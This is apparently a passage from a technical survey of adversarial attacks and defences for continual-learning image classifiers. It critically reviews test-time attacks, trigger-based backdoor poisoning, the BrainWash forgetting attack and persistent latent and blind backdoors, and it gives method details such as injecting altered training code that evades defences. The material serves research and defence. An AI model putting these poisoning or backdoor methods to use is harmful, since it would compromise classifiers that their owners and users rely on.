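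For the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, RobustBench includes a small network from 2020, certified by a different method, with a proven accuracy of 32.24%. RobustBench concentrates on tested defences, so this may not be the best certified result. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between 32.24% and 32.64%. The leading network's 73.71% has no proven lower bound. But the certified network labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly, so the leading network is far more accurate even without an attack.

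Certificates also depend on correct software. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

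## Attacks on image classifiers that keep learning

The tests in the previous section treat a classifier's weights as fixed. But many classifiers must learn new classes or adapt to new conditions after deployment, and retraining on all the old images may take too much computation, or be impossible if nobody has kept them. Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks while trying to preserve what it learned earlier. An attacker then faces a model that changes between attacks, and can often gain access to its training data as well.

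### Forgetting and its remedies

A network that learns one task and then another usually gets much worse at the first. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Training follows the gradient of the loss on the current images. If none of those images belong to the first task, nothing keeps the weights near the values that work for it.

Researchers distinguish three settings. Take the MNIST digits split into five tasks, 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on:

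- In task-incremental learning, the model receives the number of the task along with each test image, so it only has to choose between, say, 2 and 3.
- In domain-incremental learning, it does not receive the task number, but the possible answers are the same in every task. Here it would have to say whether a digit is the first or the second of its pair. Another version keeps all ten digits and rotates them by a different angle in each task.
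- In class-incremental learning, it has to choose among all ten digits, although it never saw most of them side by side in training. This is the hardest setting.

One group of remedies penalises changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, minimises

loss on the new task + λ Σᵢ Iᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the previous task, and the importance Iᵢ is the squared derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Suppose two weights are 0 after the previous task and have importances of 9 and 0.25. The new task's loss is (θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)², which alone would move both weights to 1. With λ = 1, the first weight moves only to 0.1, while the second moves to 0.8.

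Replay methods mix old data into the new training. Some store a few old images, while deep generative replay (DGR) trains a second network to produce imitations of old images. Other methods add a new part to the network for each task and freeze the older parts.

Weight penalties need no old data, but Umer and Polikar (2021) note in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* that such methods tend to fail in the class-incremental setting even without an attack.

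### How the threat model changes

An attacker with last month's weights has only a surrogate for this month's classifier. An adversarial image made on the old version must transfer to the new one. How well it transfers presumably depends on how much the update changed the weights. Targeted attacks are likely to be affected most, since targeted images generally transfer less well between networks than untargeted ones.

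The defender also has fewer images of the old classes to train on. A replay buffer holds only a small fraction of the earlier training images, as *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning* (2023) describes, and a method based on weight penalties keeps none. Adversarial training needs images to perturb, so the old classes are the hardest to protect.

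The biggest difference is that a continual learner keeps training after deployment. An attacker must poison an ordinary classifier before it is deployed, but can study a deployed continual learner and then tamper with its next batch of training images.

### Adversarial examples against continual learners

Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked continual learners at test time without altering the training data. They trained the learners on MNIST with eight methods, including EWC, DGR and iCaRL, which stores old images from near the centre of each class. They then ran targeted and untargeted versions of FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. They repeated each experiment with different random seeds, 20 times according to the tables but ten according to the text about the figures.

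These are their results for one method in each setting:

| Method and setting | No attack | FGSM, untargeted / targeted | PGD, untargeted / targeted | Carlini–Wagner, untargeted / targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, task-incremental | 98.5% | 23.6% / 32.0% | 63.1% / 83.8% | 98.5% / 77.6% |
| EWC, domain-incremental | 78.6% | 0.0% / 19.1% | 4.4% / 34.4% | not reported |
| iCaRL, class-incremental | 90.4% | 0.5% / 8.8% | 3.7% / 27.8% | 0.1% / 10.0% |

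The figures under attack make sense as the accuracy that remained, although the captions describe them as reductions in accuracy. For iCaRL the captions can't be right, because the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack would then have lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, and Khan and colleagues present the attacks as highly effective. If the figures are remaining accuracy, the 10.0% after the targeted attack is what one would expect from complete success, because a classifier that labels every image "3" is still right about the tenth of the images that are 3s.

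The domain-incremental figures also look like remaining accuracy. One passage describes these tests as using ten digits with scrambled pixels, and another as using two tasks of five digits each. The 19.1% fits the second description, since an attack that gives every image the same one of five labels would leave accuracy at 20%.

The task-incremental figures are harder to interpret. Each task has only two classes, so if each image's target was the other digit of its pair, targeted and untargeted attacks had the same goal and the two columns should agree, but they don't. If all images shared one target, a perfect attack would leave about half of them correctly labelled, so a reduction of 83.8 points would be too large for a targeted attack. But if 83.8% is the accuracy that remained, then so is the 98.5% in the same row, and the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack had no effect. For an online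 variant of EWC, the table lists a "reduction" of 98.6% from an accuracy of 98.2%, which is impossible. I would not draw any conclusion from this table.

Khan and colleagues conclude that continual learning makes a classifier easier to attack, but even their clear figures don't show this, because they tested no network trained on all the digits at once. Ordinary MNIST networks also fail under such attacks, and they don't state the perturbation budget needed for even a rough comparison with those networks. PGD also left iCaRL more accurate than a single-step attack did, which is a warning sign of a badly tuned attack if both had the same budget.

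They also claim that older tasks are easier to attack than recent ones. The tables average over all tasks, so only the plots of accuracy by task could support this. Accuracy under attack is a misleading measure here because continual learners are often worse at older tasks even without an attack. If a learner labels 88% of an old task's images correctly and 96% of a new one's, and an attack succeeds on half of the correctly labelled images in each, the accuracies under attack are 44% and 48%, although the attack was equally effective on both. A fair test would compare the attack's success rates on images that the learner labelled correctly before the attack.

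According to the abstract, an attacker can make the model misclassify any class of any task as a chosen class of any other task. But in the task-incremental setting, the model can only choose among the classes of the task it is given, so the claim can apply only to the class-incremental setting, where the paper tests one method.

### Planting a false memory

An attacker who can add training images can also plant a backdoor, which ties a trigger pattern to a chosen label. In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) used a backdoor to attack a task the model had already learned, without changing that task's training data.

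In one experiment, researchers used elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to train a small network on five versions of MNIST, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. The attacker put a 3 × 3-pixel grey square in the corner of 1% of the training images of later tasks and labelled those images "0". The attacker needed no access to the weights. At test time, the same square appeared on some of the first task's images.

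| Poisoned tasks | Task 1 accuracy, no squares in the test | Task 1 accuracy, squares on half the test images |
|---|---|---|
| none | 97.8% | not tested |
| tasks 2 to 5 | 98.0% | 68.6% |
| tasks 4 and 5 | 98.0% | 90.4% |
| task 5 only | 98.1% | 91.4% |

The model's accuracy on the first task's clean images did not fall, so it had not forgotten that task, although Umer and colleagues say the attack made it forget. Their term "false memory" is more accurate, because the model had learned a false rule about the square and applied it to a task in which the square had never appeared.

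They also write that the attacker gains complete control of the model. Assuming accuracy on the untagged half of the test images did not change, the model still labelled about 39% of the tagged images correctly after four poisoned tasks and about 85% after one, so the attack with a single poisoned task was weak. On digits split into pairs, one poisoned task lowered accuracy on tagged images to about 54%. That is close to the 50% that a completely successful attack would give if half the tagged images already belonged to the attacker's target class.

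Umer and Polikar later replaced the square with a faint frame around the digit. The frame raised black pixels from 0 to 0.03, just under the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255. They again poisoned 1% of the images in every task except the first, and attacked five methods on rotated digits in the domain-incremental setting. Without an attack, accuracy on the first task ranged from 87% to 97%. When they added the frame to every test image except the zeros, accuracy on the first task fell to 10–12% because the classifiers labeled nearly every framed digit "0". Accuracy on the other tasks hardly changed.

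Replay provides some natural protection because the learner keeps seeing clean imitations of the first task's images. To get around this, the attacker tagged real images from the first task and hid them among the training images of later tasks. An attack on a replay method therefore requires some of the target task's images, unlike an attack on a weight-penalty method.

*False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) extends the attack to colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The paper reports that poisoning 1% of a single task's data can be enough for the attack to work.

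In all of the 2020 and 2021 experiments, the attacker poisoned the final task. No clean training followed, so the experiments do not show that the false rule lasts.

### Making a learner forget

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that makes a model forget earlier tasks. It assumes that the attacker has the model's current weights and the images for its next task, but has no old images and doesn't know which continual-learning method the owner uses. The attacker adds a small perturbation to each new image without changing the labels. The attack uses no trigger, and the damage appears on clean test images.

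The attack has two steps:

1. Reconstruct stand-ins for the old images. The attacker starts from arbitrary inputs and adjusts them until the model assigns them confidently to an old class, while keeping them smooth and their internal statistics close to those stored in the network.
2. Choose the perturbations δ of the new images so that training on them does as much damage as possible to the old tasks.

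The second step solves

maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: loss on the stand-ins, using the weights θ(δ)

where θ(δ) are the weights that result from training on the perturbed images. In an ordinary adversarial example, δ affects the output directly. Here it acts through the weights, so an exact gradient would have to run back through the entire training process. Abbasi and colleagues approximate it with a single training step at a time.

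A "reckless" attacker cares only about forgetting. A "cautious" one also tries to keep accuracy on the new task high, in case the owner checks it. The table gives the average number of percentage points that EWC lost on older tasks, and its accuracy on the newest task, for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1:

| Images | Measure | Clean training | Random noise | Cautious attack | Reckless attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
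| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | points lost on older tasks | 5.2 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | accuracy on the newest task | 68.3% | 67.0% | 58.8% | 51.0% |
| miniImageNet, 10 tasks | points lost on older tasks | 3.9 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| miniImageNet, 10 tasks | accuracy on the newest task | 56.8% | 64.2% | 42.5% | 28.3% |
| tinyImageNet, 20 tasks | points lost on older tasks | 0.4 | −0.7 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
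| tinyImageNet, 20 tasks | accuracy on the newest task | 53.0% | 52.6% | 39.2% | 35.6% |

At this budget, the random-noise control shows that the attack itself caused the forgetting. The evidence is less clear at a budget of 0.3, where EWC lost 12.2 points on CIFAR-100 under random noise and 29.1 under the reckless attack. Another method, RWALK, lost more points under noise (25.5) than under the reckless attack (21.6).

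These perturbations are large. A budget of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels, and 0.3 is about 76. In the main tests, the attacker altered every image of the newest task. An owner might well notice even the cautious attack, which lowered EWC's accuracy on the newest task by 10 to 14 points at the smaller budget.

BrainWash caused about 28 points of forgetting with both reconstructed and real images. Keeping the old data secret is therefore little protection if the attacker has the weights. Stronger weight penalties reduced the forgetting only slightly and made the model worse overall. All the methods tested use weight penalties in a task-incremental setting, so it is unclear how well BrainWash would work against a learner that replays old images.

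### Backdoors that survive later training

Catastrophic forgetting can also disable an attacker's backdoor. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three known types of backdoor in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks and then continued with clean training. The backdoors stopped working after two or three more tasks because the triggers lost their influence on the output. Maps of the most influential image regions showed this change. In a photograph of a dog, the trigger in the corner mattered most at first, but the dog's face gradually became more important.

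To make a backdoor last, researchers looked for parts of the network that later training changes little. After the first task, they picked 200 neurons that were important for it and 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and those of the random ones by 0.36. Different tasks mostly relied on different neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4% between any two tasks.

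Researchers built two attacks. In the "latent" one, the attacker controls the training of a single task, and later tasks use clean data and code. The attacker ranks neurons by the importance measure used in elastic weight consolidation (EWC), selects most of the top 2%, adds a small constant to their weights, and trains the network to link them with the trigger.

In the "blind" attack, the attacker never sees the data or the model, but gets altered code into the owner's training software. The code adds triggers to a few images and changes the loss so that the network learns them. It also penalises updates that would weaken the backdoor or reduce accuracy on earlier tasks. This code keeps running in every later task, so only the latent attack shows that a backdoor can survive clean training.

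The latent attack placed a black square of 4 × 4 pixels on 5% of the first task's images. It succeeded on about 90% of triggered images on average across six continual-learning methods, two networks and three image sets, with a lowest rate of 82%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 4 to 5 points in most of the group averages. With one of the weight-penalty methods, the latent and blind attacks had average success rates of 90% and 92% over the five tasks, compared with 73% to 75% for the three older backdoors.

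The attack also worked with a physical trigger, an orange ball. After training, the network labelled 82% to 86% of new photographs containing the ball as "cat". Two existing defences lowered the success rate only from 90% to 89.5% and 88%, but the attacker had changed the training loss specifically to evade them.

These results come from experiments on small images and sequences of five or ten tasks. Guo and colleagues tested only the task-incremental setting. In the class-incremental setting, new classes compete with the attacker's target label, which could weaken the backdoor.

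### Keeping robustness from one task to the next

As a classifier learns new tasks, it can lose robustness before it loses accuracy. Suppose an image lies 1.0 from the nearest decision boundary after the first task, and training on later tasks moves the boundary to 0.2 from the image. The classifier still labels the image correctly, so its clean accuracy does not change, but an attacker now needs a perturbation only a fifth as large.

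*Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (2023) measured this kind of loss on CIFAR-100 split into tasks. Adversarial distillation, which trains the updated model to imitate the old one on adversarial images, was not enough on its own because the loss function still became steeper and more curved around old images. Adding a training term that kept the loss function flat there improved robustness. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2023) combined adversarial training with replay and adjusted the logits of old and new classes during training. It also made this adjustment inside the attack, which is the right way to test such a defence, and reported that the model remained robust.

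*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) presents AdvCL, three additions to existing continual-learning methods. One smooths the model's response around each input, and the others control how the representations of different tasks align. The paper reports less forgetting and, in most cases, better robustness with equal or better standard performance. That comparison measures robustness with PGD, and gains under PGD have often shrunk or disappeared under stronger attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) considers a related problem, in which new kinds of attack appear over time.

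None of this protects against poisoned training data. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that every main remedy for forgetting can also preserve a backdoor. A weight penalty protects the weights that contain the backdoor, a replay buffer can store poisoned images and repeatedly show them to the model, and a frozen part of the network keeps any backdoor it has learned.

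Their defence therefore tries to remove poisoned images before each task. It passes the images of each class through a fixed pretrained network and sorts the results into two clusters. Images with the same trigger should lie close together, so the defence treats the tighter cluster as suspicious unless the clusters are similar in size and the class is not unusually large. It trains a new part of the network on the remaining images, then corrects the labels of some suspicious images and puts them back. This recovery step matters because a clean class can also split unevenly.

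Lin and colleagues report that their method consistently beat strong continual-learning baselines. An obvious adaptive attack would vary the trigger from image to image so that the poisoned images no longer form a tight cluster. Guo and colleagues found that using random colours and positions for the trigger lowered their latent attack's success rate by only 2 to 5 points, although they had to poison 15% of the first task's images.

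### Test-time and training-time attacks compared

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Training images altered | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial examples | the weights, a surrogate model or queries | none | may fail after the next update |
| trigger in later tasks | a way to add training images | 1% of each poisoned task | not tested with clean training afterwards |
| BrainWash | the weights and the newest task's images | up to all of the newest task | probably until the model relearns the old tasks |
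| blind backdoor | altered code in the owner's training software | about 5% of one task | as long as the code runs, in the tests |
| latent backdoor | control of one task's training | about 5% of that task | through four to nine clean tasks |

Adversarial examples require the least access, but the attacker usually has to compute a perturbation for each image and may have to recompute it when the model changes. A backdoor requires more access at the start, but the attacker can then add the same trigger to any image without computing anything, accessing the weights or querying the model.

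The attacks also leave different evidence. An adversarial example leaves no trace in the training data or the weights, so the owner can only look for it among the images the classifier receives. Poisoned images may still be in the owner's records, where a wrong label can reveal them even if the trigger is invisible. The latent backdoor may leave the owner no poisoned images to check, because the attacker ran the training that inserted it and may hand over only the weights.

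An owner who keeps a few hundred clean test images from every old task, and tests the classifier on them after each update, would probably notice the forgetting that BrainWash causes. The owner would probably miss the backdoors that Umer and colleagues tested in 2020, which lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 2 points in every task. A latent backdoor lowers accuracy by 4 or 5 points, which the owner might notice, but continual learners often lose that much through ordinary forgetting.
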